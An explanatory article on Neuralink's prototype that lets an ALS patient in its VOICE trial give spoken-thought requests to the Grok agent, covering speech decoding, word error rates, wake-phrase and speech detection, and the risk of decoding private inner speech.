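# Thought-driven computer control with Neuralink's implant and the Grok agent

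## What Neuralink showed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, published a video of an experimental system that lets a man who has lost his speech give a task to Grok, an AI agent, without using his hands or making a sound. The man thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and then the task. Software picks the words out of his brain activity and passes them to Grok, which carries out the task on a computer. For the small task in the video, Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube, according to *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a detailed account from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

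The man is Kenneth Shock, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and takes part in VOICE, Neuralink's early trial of its implant for people who can no longer speak. Engineers built most of what the video shows during a 72-hour session at his home, a "hackathon" in programmers' slang. They watched Shock use the system in his ordinary surroundings, took comments from him and his family, and changed the software on the spot, as Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, reports. 新智元 counts eight features:

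- Speech detection: software recognises from brain signals when Shock starts and stops trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button.
- Live signal display: a screen shows how strong the signals are and where they arise, and Shock can test which way of saying words in his head produces the most activity.
- Bloom: a phone app runs the speech decoder, the software that turns brain activity into words. Shock used it to order a coffee in a café.
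- iPhone keyboard: decoded words go straight into any app that accepts typing.
- Error correction: the keyboard offers likely replacements when the decoder gets a word wrong.
- Lock-screen start: Shock can begin speaking through Bloom without unlocking the phone.
- Phone calls: a synthetic voice goes directly into the call's microphone channel.
- Grok trigger: the wake phrase "Hey Neuralink" marks what follows as a request to the agent.

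The phrase "eight features in 72 hours" oversimplifies how the features were developed. 新智元 also reports that Neuralink had worked on Bloom for months before the session, and Antipov credits the session with most of the features, not all of them. The date of the session is also unclear. 新智元 puts it a few days before the video, but it probably took place weeks before, because Antipov says the engineers kept improving some prototypes in the weeks after the session, and some of the phone recordings show those improved versions. The footage is best understood as a selection from a longer period of work rather than a record of what was running at the end of the third day.

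Nearly all of this information comes from Neuralink. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, relies on the company's post on X, and Antipov relies on its video. The account may be accurate, but several articles that agree on a point still amount to one source.

### From cursor to speech to agent

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or words for a computer. The idea predates Neuralink by decades. *Neuralink*, an investors' profile of the company by Zou, Sehgal and Sundar, credits Jacques Vidal with coining the term in the 1970s and Phillip Kennedy with the first human implant in 1998. University researchers then did most of the work for about twenty years before companies began their own trials.

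Neuralink's device is the N1 implant. To fit it, a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from nearby nerve cells. *The Merge* (Vance) describes this operation on Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. The device is about the size of a US quarter. It communicates with a MacBook or an iPhone over Bluetooth and charges wirelessly, according to *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026).

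It is less clear how many electrodes a speech participant has. *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, gives a figure of over 1,000 for the N1 in a British trial of device control. Quintet gives 3,000 recording channels for a VOICE participant called Terry. The larger number could mean a newer version of the implant or more than one implant in the same person. Which figure applies to Shock is unknown. The difference matters because more channels generally give a decoder more data.

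Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, used his implant to move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. He had previously tapped at a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The decoder in such a system turns intended movement into a direction, a speed or a click. When the cursor drifts, the user sees this and steers it back before clicking.

Speech decoding uses the same kind of signal, but from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Because the output is a word instead of a position on the screen, the user can't correct an error partway through, but can communicate much more with the same effort. Willett (2025), in slides for a hearing of the German Ethics Council, summarized the field's progress for people with ALS and brainstem stroke as a move from point-and-click to speech. Neuralink's own figure, published the day before the Grok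 video, is 75 words a minute from one VOICE participant, as IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports.

Press accounts describe Shock as "thinking" the words, which could mean either attempted speech or inner speech. In attempted speech, a person tries to say the words with the speech muscles, whether or not any sound results. In inner speech, the person says them silently in the mind without trying to move. Antipov describes signals that accompany an attempt to pronounce words, and adds that the system does not read thoughts in general. 新智元 describes reciting the phrase silently. Antipov's account is more likely, because 新智元 also writes that the speech detector detects when the motor cortex is preparing for speech.

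An AI agent receives a goal and takes the actions itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for the user to act on. A computer-use agent reads the screen and operates the mouse, keyboard and programs until it has finished the task.

新智元 attributes the agent's appeal to how few instructions the user has to give. Controlling a cursor by thought requires small instructions such as "left a little" and "click". One task can take dozens or hundreds of these, and the user has to watch throughout. An agent can work out the steps from one sentence. The number of electrodes and the speed of decoding limit how much a person can communicate through an implant, so turning one sentence into many operations lets the user do more without new hardware.

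This argument seems right about effort, but users also stop checking the steps they no longer take. A user moving a cursor towards the wrong button can still steer away from it, but if one word of a sentence comes out wrong, the agent may quickly and competently complete the wrong task.

The implant in this system records brain activity, and Grok receives a request, presumably as text, and acts on a computer. No published account describes Grok sending signals back into Shock's brain. He finds out what the agent has done by looking at the screen. 新智元 also writes that Musk has plugged Grok directly into the human brain, which is an important error.

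### Who makes Grok

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance, and his AI company, called xAI at the time, launched Grok. In August 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2024) listed him as chief executive of both Neuralink and xAI. In October 2026, 新智元 called Grok's maker "SpaceXSI". That would suggest the AI business now belongs with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, but one outlet's spelling is weak evidence for a corporate name.

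Musk is the link between the two companies under either name. That link is enough to explain why Neuralink picked Grok, so the choice is weak evidence that Grok suits the job better than a rival agent would.

Another Neuralink participant had already used Grok. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* is about Bradford Smith, who moves a cursor with his implant and has had Grok's help in writing replies to people. The worry in his case was that the replies might not express what he meant. In the October prototype, Grok takes actions on the computer on Shock's behalf, which can go wrong in more ways than helping to write replies.

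### Kenneth Shock

ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, gradually taking away movement and speech, but it can leave the ability to think intact. A speech BCI works because the brain still issues the commands for speaking, which the implant picks up before they reach muscles that no longer respond. The order in which abilities are lost varies from person to person. Terry, for example, has bulbar-onset ALS, which affects speech and swallowing first, according to Quintet.

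Shock received his implant in January 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*, a post on a vendor's blog that follows Neuralink's announcements. Basenor's *Neuralink VOICE Trial* (2026) reports that by the end of March his wife, Cheryl, was talking about the prospect of hearing him again after four years of silence, and that Neuralink was working to give the system his original voice. He called her through the system during the October session.

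Accounts of his illness are not fully consistent. 新智元 says he was diagnosed seven years ago, which would put the diagnosis in about 2019. But the same article also says that he had been paralysed for seven years and that he phoned his wife for the first time in seven years. If he had been silent for four years by March 2026, he stopped speaking around 2022. The simplest explanation is that seven years is the time since diagnosis and 新智元 mistakenly reused the number elsewhere. Even so, the 2019 date is approximate and rests on one press account.

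A more important question is how much Shock can still move. Before the session he had to press a button to start decoding and again to stop. 新智元 describes him doing this by hand, and elsewhere calls him severely paralysed. Both could be true, because VOICE admits people with "impaired upper limb function", as TrialX's *VOICE* puts it, and such impairment can fall well short of total paralysis. He most likely has some usable hand movement, but nobody outside the study can tell how reliable or tiring it is.

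This matters for safety because a person who can press a button can halt an agent even if the decoder fails. Someone who cannot move at all has to stop the agent through the same decoder that may have misinterpreted the request, or rely on someone in the room. VOICE requires each participant to have a stable caregiver, according to the entry in Clinical Trials Finder, so someone should usually be there. But a successful demonstration with Shock does not show that the system would be safe for a user who is completely paralysed and alone.

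Shock was probably the second participant in VOICE. TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds* calls him Neuralink's "second patient", but he can't have been the second person to receive any Neuralink device, since 26 people had one by 20 May 2026 on Quintet's count. Being second in VOICE would also fit Quintet's description of Terry as the third. 新智元 labels Shock "P21". If that label counts everyone with a Neuralink implant, it fits too, since he received his in January and the total had reached 26 by May.

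In September 2026 a Neuralink video showed a participant telling his wife "I love you". Quintet identifies him as Terry and gives details of Terry's career and diagnosis. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) identifies the man in a similar video as Kenneth Shock, and Darth Sahara's *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) refers to the second VOICE participant, who would also be Shock. Reporters may have mixed up the two men, or Neuralink may have released two similar clips in one week, as Darth Sahara's article appeared on a Thursday and Quintet dates the Terry video to the Friday. Until this is resolved, details from the September coverage cannot safely be attributed to Shock.

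### How far along it is

Neuralink calls the Grok link a prototype. According to Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, the company presents it as an early demonstration of how BCIs will let people work with AI directly. The implant is also investigational. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved it, and only trial volunteers can receive it. Quintet expects wider availability to be years away.

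Some parts of the system have been used by far more people than others. At least 26 people have received a Neuralink implant, most of them outside the speech trial. At least three had joined VOICE by September. Only one user of the Grok trigger is publicly known, and Гоменюк reports that the test on him succeeded. Even a good safety record for the surgery, or a fast and accurate speech decoder, would provide little evidence of how often "Hey Neuralink" fails to fire or fires by mistake. Press accounts of the Grok link don't give the number of attempts, the failure rate or the time from the thought to the agent's first action.

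Opening YouTube does not fill that gap. Computer-use agents were handling far longer jobs by autumn 2026, so there was little doubt that the agent could do its part. The clip adds evidence that a request can get from Shock's brain to the agent at all. Mistakes in this task are also easy to correct. If the decoder gets a word wrong or the wake phrase fires by accident, the user can close the unwanted web page. The same mistake in a request to send a message or pay a bill could be hard to undo.

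## Decoding attempted speech into text

Grok needs a request in words, so software first has to turn Kenneth Shock's attempt to speak into text. Neuralink has published little about how its decoder does this, but university teams have described theirs in detail, and those all work in broadly the same way. Electrodes record activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and software summarises it in short slices of time. A neural network then estimates which speech sound the person is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into a sentence.

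### From nerve cells to speech sounds

Each speech sound requires its own combination of movements. For example, the lips close for "b" and the tip of the tongue rises for "d". Nerve cells in the motor cortex fire in a different pattern for each sound, and these patterns still arise when a person with ALS tries to speak.

One of the best-documented systems is one that a team at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) built for Casey Harrell, a man with ALS. It records from 256 sites in four brain areas linked to speech, according to *A.L.S. Stole His Voice. A.I. Retrieved It* by Blackrock Neurotech, which made the electrodes. The electrodes sit on square arrays 3.2 millimetres wide and reach 1.5 millimetres into the cortex.

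Each electrode records a rapidly changing voltage. For each electrode, software counts the voltage spikes, which suggest that a nearby cell has fired, and measures the signal's power at the frequencies typical of such spikes. It totals both measurements over bins that usually last 20 milliseconds, so 256 electrodes produce 512 numbers per bin.

A recurrent neural network, a model that carries information forward from earlier inputs, processes these lists in order. It outputs a set of probabilities for phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". English has about 40 phonemes. The UC Davis network produced a new set every 80 milliseconds, an average of ten per word at 75 words a minute.

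The designers trained the network to recognise phonemes rather than whole words, which would have required examples of every word the user might want. Phonemes are few, and each one occurs in many sentences, so a person can supply enough examples in hours. The decoder can then produce words that the user never said in training, as long as its dictionary lists their pronunciation.

### From speech sounds to words

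If software wrote down the most likely sound at each moment, the text would often look misspelled. A language model makes the output usable by estimating which sequences of words are more likely than others. In the UC Davis system, a search program first produced the 100 most likely sentences. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software then ranked them by combining scores from the neural network, the search program and OPT, a large language model.

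Suppose someone tries to say "pay the phone bill", and the network gives the last word a 60% chance of starting with "p" and a 40% chance of starting with "b". Using the brain signal alone, the system would output "pay the phone pill". But if the language model rates "phone bill" as 1,000 times more likely than "phone pill", multiplying the two scores puts "bill" ahead by more than 600 to 1. Real systems apply the same principle but weight the scores.

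The language model is much less help in distinguishing "call Dan" from "call Jan". Both are ordinary English, so the decoder has to rely on the brain signal to tell them apart, even when that signal is weak. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, also warns that a language model that corrects errors from context may complete a sentence with a meaning the patient did not intend.

The mistakes that remain after this stage therefore tend to be fluent. A carer who reads "pay the phone pill" will suspect a mistake, but if the user meant "call Dan", only the user will notice that "call Jan" is wrong.

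The decoder also cannot produce a word that is missing from its dictionary, and will choose one that sounds similar instead. A vocabulary of 125,000 words covers nearly all everyday conversation, but requests to a computer are more likely to contain surnames, file names and the names of new apps. Engineers can add these by hand, but Neuralink has not disclosed whether it does so for its participants.

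### What Neuralink has confirmed

Neuralink's system follows the same basic steps. The company demonstrated it with Shock in March 2026. ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* afterward reported that the software decodes phonemes, combines them into words and plays them in the patient's original voice. Darth Sahara describes the input as the signals that Shock's brain sends to his tongue and larynx. Both accounts are based on Neuralink's own material.

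The implant's location also fits, since Quintet reports that Terry, another VOICE participant, has his in the speech motor region. Neuralink's stated vocabulary of 125,000 words is the same size as in the Stanford and UC Davis studies. The match suggests that Neuralink borrowed part of the published design, or at least chose its vocabulary to allow comparison.

Public accounts leave out the width of the time bins, the type of neural network and the language model. Of these, the language model matters most for commands, because a decoder that relies heavily on one can score well on ordinary sentences even when the brain signal is poor, but do badly on names.

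The signal can also weaken after surgery. 江流川 recounts that in an earlier Neuralink trial, some electrode threads pulled back from the brain tissue, leaving fewer working channels, and the company recovered performance by changing its algorithms. In a speech system, the user would probably notice such a loss as more wrong words over time. Someone reading only the output might miss it, because the language model would keep the sentences fluent.

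### Training the decoder and the user

Each user needs a decoder fitted to their own signals because the electrodes record from different cells in each person's brain. In a typical training session, a sentence appears on a screen and the participant tries to say it while the implant records. The software has the sentence but no record of when each sound began, so the usual training method accounts for all possible timings and adjusts the decoder's neural network until the correct sequence of phonemes becomes likely.

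Speech decoders can be trained quickly. Harrell's system reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary with 30 minutes of training data, according to Blackrock Neurotech. With another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90% on a 125,000-word vocabulary.

Noqta's *Neuralink's VOICE Trial Restores Speech for ALS Patient Using Brain Implant* (2026) reports that Shock's training had three stages, in which he spoke phrases aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally only imagined saying them. hi-tech.ua's *Neuralink voiced the thoughts of a person who cannot speak* adds that the spoken phrases let the system learn which brain activity went with which words. Neither outlet is a strong source, but the two accounts agree.

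Shock's speaking aloud seems to conflict with the four years of silence his wife described. He could probably still make sounds in early 2026, but other people could no longer understand them. Similarly, only Harrell's care partner could follow his speech, at about seven words a minute, according to The Star's *Text-to-speech brain implant restores ALS patient's voice* (2024).

It makes sense to start with spoken phrases because they come with a sound recording, which helps to match brain activity to phonemes. Each later stage should be less tiring than the one before, since mouthing takes less breath and imagining takes no movement. But brain activity changes with the manner of speaking, so a decoder trained only on spoken phrases would probably make more mistakes on imagined ones until it had examples of those too. For the same reason, a user who drifts from one manner to another during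 a long day could get more errors without knowing why.

"Imagining" here probably means attempted speech, because Darth Sahara writes that the user has to try to pronounce the words. Decoding inner speech is a separate and less reliable technique.

The live signal display, one of the features from the 72-hour session, trains the user instead of the decoder. People cannot feel which way of trying to speak makes their nerve cells fire most. With the display, Shock can try several ways and compare them on the spot. 新智元 calls this closed-loop neurofeedback, because Shock and the model adapt to each other. Neuralink already had a real-time view of the channels for Terry, and Quintet reports that it lit up with activity when he tried to speak. Using the display to practise may be new in Shock's version.

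The way a user attempts speech probably matters. When the UC Davis team had Harrell try several ways of speaking, he communicated markedly better when he attempted speech silently than when he used his voice.

The strongest signal is not always the most useful, because a decoder has to tell sounds apart. A way of speaking that produced a lot of activity in the same pattern for every word would look impressive on the display but decode badly. Comparing accuracy before and after the user changes technique would be a better test, but press accounts of the session include no such figures. Shock or his wife could still check the display before he gives the agent an important task, and expect mistakes if the activity looks much weaker than usual.

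### How to count errors

Researchers usually measure a speech decoder by its word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words and I the number of added words. N is the number of words the person intended.

Word error rate counts every substituted, missing or added word equally, however much it changes the meaning. Suppose a user intends the ten words, "Send the report to Dan today but don't copy Maria," and the decoder produces, "Send a report to Dan later today but copy Maria." It has replaced "the" with "a", added "later" and dropped "don't". Three errors in ten intended words give a word error rate of 30%. The first error is harmless and the second hardly matters, but the third sends Maria a report that the user wanted to keep from her.

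Papers and press releases often give accuracy instead, which is normally 100% minus the word error rate. Calculating either one requires knowing what the user meant to say. In a prompted test, the researchers chose the sentence and can compare the output with it. When users choose their own words, the researchers have to ask them what they meant.

### Neuralink's figures and earlier results

In 2023 two teams showed that speech implants could work at close to a useful speed. A Stanford-led team worked with a woman with ALS who could no longer form speech sounds clearly. Its system was more than three times as fast as the previous record, according to Brown University (2023). A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked with a severely paralysed woman, whose decoded speech also animated a talking face on a screen. Both systems got roughly one word in four wrong, and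 Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives a median error rate of 25% for the UCSF system.

The 2024 UC Davis study largely solved the accuracy problem for Harrell. His system maintained 97.5% accuracy in 84 sessions over 32 weeks, and he used it for 248 hours of conversation, according to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024). Its error rate is about the same as that of people without a disability reading a paragraph aloud, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*. He was slow at first but averaged 56 words a minute in later home use, according to UC Davis Health (2026).

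Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute, published on 28 October 2026, comes from one participant's first week. IT之家 gives the word error rate as 5.8% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, had presented data from it at the 2026 meeting of NEALS, a network of ALS researchers.

The table compares the four results. The speeds and error rates come from 江流川 for Stanford, Scientific American for UCSF, *A Lost Voice Regained* for UC Davis and IT之家 for Neuralink.

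| Team and year | Words per minute | Word error rate | Vocabulary | Position of electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 | In the cortex |
| UCSF, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 | On the brain's surface |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 125,000 | In the cortex |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 | In the cortex |

The tests were too different to rank the systems, although Neuralink's reported results nearly match the fastest system's speed and come second on accuracy. UCSF's decoder chose from a far smaller vocabulary, which makes the task easier. Harrell spoke slowly, which gives a decoder more signal for each sound, and his 2.5% error rate came after months of training data, whereas Neuralink's figure comes from the first week. The participants also differed in how much they could still move their mouths, and nobody has tested two of these systems on the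 same person.

The fairest comparison is probably with Harrell's second day of use, when about 10% of words were wrong with a vocabulary of the same size. Neuralink's 5.8% in a first week looks very good by comparison. Its hardware may explain some of the difference, since Scientific American reports that its device has 1,024 electrodes, while each of the arrays used at UC Davis has 64. But a week allows many more hours of training than two days, and Neuralink has not said how many hours there were.

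The "first week" is the first week of use according to the text of IT之家's report, but the first week after implantation according to its headline and 江流川. The first week of use is more plausible because patients need time to recover from surgery. Harrell, for example, began using his system 25 days after his operation.

Neuralink has not named the participant, who could be Shock, Terry or someone who joined the trial later. Shock had his operation in January, and Neuralink showed him using the decoder in March. If he had reached 75 words a minute in his first week, the company would have had good reason to say so then. A later participant therefore seems more likely, though this is a guess. The figures can't be taken as measurements of Shock's decoder, let alone of the requests he gives to Grok.

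The conditions of the test are also missing. 江流川 points out that 75 words a minute could be a peak or an average, and that the participant may have repeated prepared sentences or spoken freely. A person who peaks at 75 might average 50 over an hour. Prepared sentences tend to be ordinary English, which suits the language model, so free speech could have a higher error rate. By contrast, when Paradromics, a rival implant maker, announced real-time speech in September 2026, it stated that its participant had moved from sentences chosen by researchers to her own words.

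According to IT之家, Neuralink has also not reported separate results for text and voice, or how stable performance was after the first week. The precision of the error rate also depends on the size of the test. If it covered 500 words, 5.8% would be 29 errors, and chance alone could easily have put the rate anywhere from about 4% to 8%.

The speed is less than half that of normal English conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute according to The Star, though IT之家's headline describes it as close to normal. It would still be a very large improvement for someone who picks out letters with their eyes. It is also more than enough for giving an agent instructions. A ten-word request takes eight seconds, so accuracy matters more than speed for this use.

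### What 5.8% means for a command

An error rate of 5.8% is about one wrong word in 17. A listener in conversation can usually guess the right word or ask, but for commands the relevant measure is how often the whole instruction comes out as intended.

If each word has a 5.8% chance of being wrong, it has a 94.2% chance of being right. If the errors are also independent, so that a mistake in one word makes a mistake in the next no more likely, the chance that all ten words of an instruction are right is 0.942 multiplied by itself ten times:

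0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

So about 55% of ten-word instructions would come out perfect, and 45% would contain at least one mistake. Shorter requests do better. The same calculation gives 74% for five words and 30% for twenty. This is a practical reason to keep requests short, although a very short one leaves the agent to guess more of what the user wants. (The calculation is slightly rough, because the word error rate also counts added words.)

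Real errors are not independent, because the language model chooses whole sentences and one wrongly decoded sound can change several words. Someone who tries to say "book a table for two at eight" might get "book a table for today", which loses three words but still reads naturally. Errors also cluster when the user is tired or the signal is weak, and in sentences with unusual names.

The 55% changes a great deal if errors cluster. One hundred ten-word instructions contain 1,000 words, of which 58 would be wrong. If each error fell in a different instruction, only 42 instructions would be perfect. If the errors came in randomly placed pairs, about 75 would be perfect. If every word in a failed instruction was wrong, about 94 would be perfect. All three results fit a word error rate of 5.8%, so Neuralink's figure isn't enough to determine how often a command succeeds, and someone would have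 to count whole commands to find out.

Clustering probably makes 55% too pessimistic for ordinary sentences. But commands may be harder, because they contain more names and fewer words that the language model can predict from context. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Many decoding errors would be harmless. An agent that receives "open you tube" will almost certainly open YouTube, even though the decoder made two errors in a two-word request. Swapping "a" for "the" rarely changes what a computer should do, and a garbled request may at least prompt the agent to ask again.

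Decoding errors are dangerous when they produce a sensible instruction with a different meaning. "Turn off" can become "turn on", "fifteen" can become "fifty", and a message can go to the wrong person. 江流川 writes that a few wrong words matter little in a chat, but much more when a patient is trying to report chest pain or refuse a treatment. The language model is least able to prevent these errors because both versions are normal English.

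An agent cannot reliably catch a decoding mistake that leaves a plausible sentence. If the user says "don't send it" and the agent receives "send it", nothing in the text shows that a word is missing. A carer in the room can't catch the mistake either, because they heard nothing. Only Shock knows what he meant, so he has to see the decoded words before the agent acts on them. The keyboard built during the session offers replacements for wrong words, but that only helps if he notices the mistake.

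## Detecting the start of speech and the wake phrase

A speech decoder can produce text from brain activity even when Shock doesn't mean to say anything. So before sending a request to Grok, the software has to determine whether he is trying to speak, which words he is trying to say, and whether he means them for the agent or for a person in the room. The decoder only identifies the words, so Neuralink added a speech detector to identify when he is trying to speak. The wake phrase "Hey Neuralink" marks requests meant for the agent.

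Any of these can go wrong while the others work. Suppose Shock tells his wife, "Hey, Neuralink called this morning." The software could detect the speech, decode every word correctly and still start the agent.

### From a button to automatic detection

Until the October session, Shock had to press a button before and after speaking. In a similar routine shown in a September video, the participant, whom The News International identifies as Shock, started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. Pressing a button is hard for someone with ALS, and it slows every reply. But the button also keeps private thoughts out of the output, because the software decodes speech only between the first press and the second.

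Neural voice activity detection replaces the button. 新智元 says that software constantly monitors the implant's signals and distinguishes a resting brain from the motor cortex activity that precedes speech. It also says the decoder starts within milliseconds, but it gives no measurement and its style is excitable, so the figure may be the outlet's own.

Neuralink has not published how it detects the start of speech. In a typical detector, a small classifier estimates many times a second the probability that the user is trying to speak. If the probability stays above a threshold for long enough, decoding starts. The software can also keep the last second or so of signal in memory so that the decoder can include the first sound. Without that stored signal, a slow detector could cause the decoder to miss the "Hey" in the wake phrase.

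The UC Davis system uses a rule of this kind for mouse clicks, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). It registers a click only when "click" is more probable than "no click" for a minimum share of a 70-millisecond window, which the user, Casey Harrell, can adjust. A similar setting for speech would let Shock make the detector stricter when it triggers by mistake.

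*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, notes that the UC Davis system was already detecting speech automatically in 2024. Harrell has since used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, for up to 19 hours at a stretch. Between sentences, it waits for him to try to speak or to select a button with his eyes. This is good evidence that a person can use automatic detection in daily life. However, the accuracy figures from those hours measure how accurately the system decoded his sentences, and a decoder can do well on that measure and still start when he doesn't want it to.

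Some designs have no separate speech detector. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists a streaming system with "implicit speech detection" that produced its first output about a second after a detected attempt to speak.

A detector's score also depends heavily on the test, and one that does well on prepared clips can still raise constant false alarms in use. *BrainPhone* (2026) reports results for consumer headsets that record from the scalp. On recordings that the researchers had already cut into speech and pauses, the software distinguished them with 88.57% accuracy. On continuous recordings, it found 77.2% of utterances and raised 5.6 false alarms a minute, or more than 5,000 in a 16-hour day. An implant gets a far cleaner signal, so these numbers don't predict how Shock's detector performs.

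### How long a silence ends a request

The software also needs a rule for when a sentence is over. The 2024 UC Davis system ended a sentence after six seconds without detected speech, or sooner if Harrell selected a button with his eyes. He averaged about 32 words a minute, or one word every 1.9 seconds, so a one-second limit would have cut him off between words. At Neuralink's reported 75 words a minute, a word takes 0.8 seconds, so two or three seconds might be enough for a fluent user, but people with ALS also stop to rest, swallow or cough.

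After the silence, the UC Davis software processes the whole sentence again. For sentences under 20 words, Card and colleagues measured a median of 2.1 seconds for this step with their older decoder and 1.2 seconds with the newer one. With a six-second limit, the agent would therefore receive a request seven or eight seconds after the last word.

Such a wait is painful in conversation, but it hardly matters with an agent that may then work for several minutes. A short limit is also much riskier with an agent. If Shock pauses in the middle of "Delete the photos that are out of focus", the agent could receive "Delete the photos". One sensible design would allow a longer silence whenever a sentence begins with the wake phrase. 新智元 reports only that the system goes to sleep as soon as the user has finished, not how long a pause Neuralink allows.

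### Attempted and inner speech in practice

With attempted speech, the detector can look for the user's intention to move, even if the attempt is silent. Harrell first used his voice and later switched to moving his face muscles silently, which he found less tiring. In tests with prompted sentences, he reached more than 99% accuracy at 30.6 words a minute with his voice and 96.5% at 49.7 words a minute silently. In someone with very little movement left, silent attempts and inner speech can look the same from outside, which may be why press accounts mix them up.

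Inner speech would take even less effort. But people also use it to count, read, remember things and rehearse what they might say, and a decoder that responds to inner speech could pick up any of this. A detector may not be able to exclude this private speech by looking for preparation to speak, because *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* found that a preparatory brain signal typical of movement also precedes speech sounds that people produce only in their minds.

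Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested how far the two overlap. They recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people: T12, T15 (Harrell), T16 and T17. T16 had lost clear speech to a stroke, and the others to ALS. T17 depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes, while the other three could still make sounds that strangers couldn't understand.

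In the basic experiment, the participants attempted to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. A simple classifier predicted each word from half a second of brain activity. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Using activity from one speech area, the classifier did better than chance on all four activities for three of the four participants. For T12, it identified 97.9% of the words she attempted to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. For T16, it identified more of the words she heard (92.1%) than of the words she attempted to say (80%).

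A word produced a similar pattern whether the person attempted it or only imagined it, but the imagined version was weaker, at roughly half strength in T12. A detector that relies on strength could therefore mistake a vivid thought for a weak attempt. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026), eight people repeated syllables in a soft or loud inner voice inside an MRI scanner, and the louder inner voice came with more activity in speech motor areas. This suggests that an emphatic thought is more likely than a quiet one to cross a detector's threshold, though it is only a hint about implants because MRI measures blood flow rather than the firing of cells.

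Kunz and colleagues also found a better way to separate the two. They mixed attempted and imagined words at random, so that slow drift in the signal could not explain a difference. Then they averaged the activity for each and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / |c_attempted − c_inner|

Here c_attempted and c_inner are lists of the average activity on each electrode. The researchers call v the "motor-intent" dimension. For a new stretch of activity x, a detector could calculate x · v, which is higher the more the activity resembles an attempt to speak, and compare it with a threshold. Attempted and imagined versions of a word differed at least about as much as different words did, even in T17. When the researchers removed this dimension from the data, their classifier still identified the words about as well but confused attempted and imagined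 speech far more often.

### Decoding thoughts the user meant to keep private

Whole imagined sentences could also be decoded. Three participants imagined saying sentences shown on a screen, each in the way that suited them. At one point, Harrell imagined moving his mouth and a well-known actor's voice coming out. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, error rates for T15 and T16 were between 26% and 54%, in tests of only 15 to 29 sentences each. The participants preferred inner speech because it was less work and looked more natural.

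Neuralink's 5.8% is far below these rates for a vocabulary of the same size. Better hardware might account for some of the gap, but the gap is easier to explain if Neuralink's participant was attempting to speak.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance in all three people. So designing a system for attempted speech does not by itself prevent it from decoding private thoughts.

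The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. T12 memorised three arrows and moved a joystick in those directions. Activity in her speech area revealed the sequence, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The activity did not reveal what she was remembering when it was a single arrow or the shape of a line. It revealed more when the researchers told her to remember in words rather than in pictures. The effect was weaker in T16.

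In another task, T15 and T16 silently counted coloured shapes on a grid. The researchers restricted the decoder to the numbers one to twenty, and the numbers it produced tended to rise as the count went on.

Finally, the researchers asked the same two people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. For T15, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words on the verbal prompts and 5.8 when he tried to clear his mind. For T16, the averages were 9.3 and 4.6. Most of the output was gibberish, and the team could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, so the current risk is that stray fragments will be decoded. But the decoder still produced about five words each time the participants tried to think of nothing, so one that runs all day needs some way to block this output.

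### Two safeguards

One safeguard is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. Kunz and colleagues gave a neural network attempted sentences labelled with their speech sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. The resulting decoder handled attempted speech about as well as before and almost stopped responding to inner speech. They tested this only on recordings, with sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, not in live use.

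Shock's training may have done the opposite. Particle News' *neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for als patient*, like Noqta, describes a final stage in which he only imagined the sentences. If "imagined" means true inner speech, the engineers taught the decoder to turn it into words. That would make the system less tiring to use, but keeping thoughts private would depend more on the speech detector and the wake phrase.

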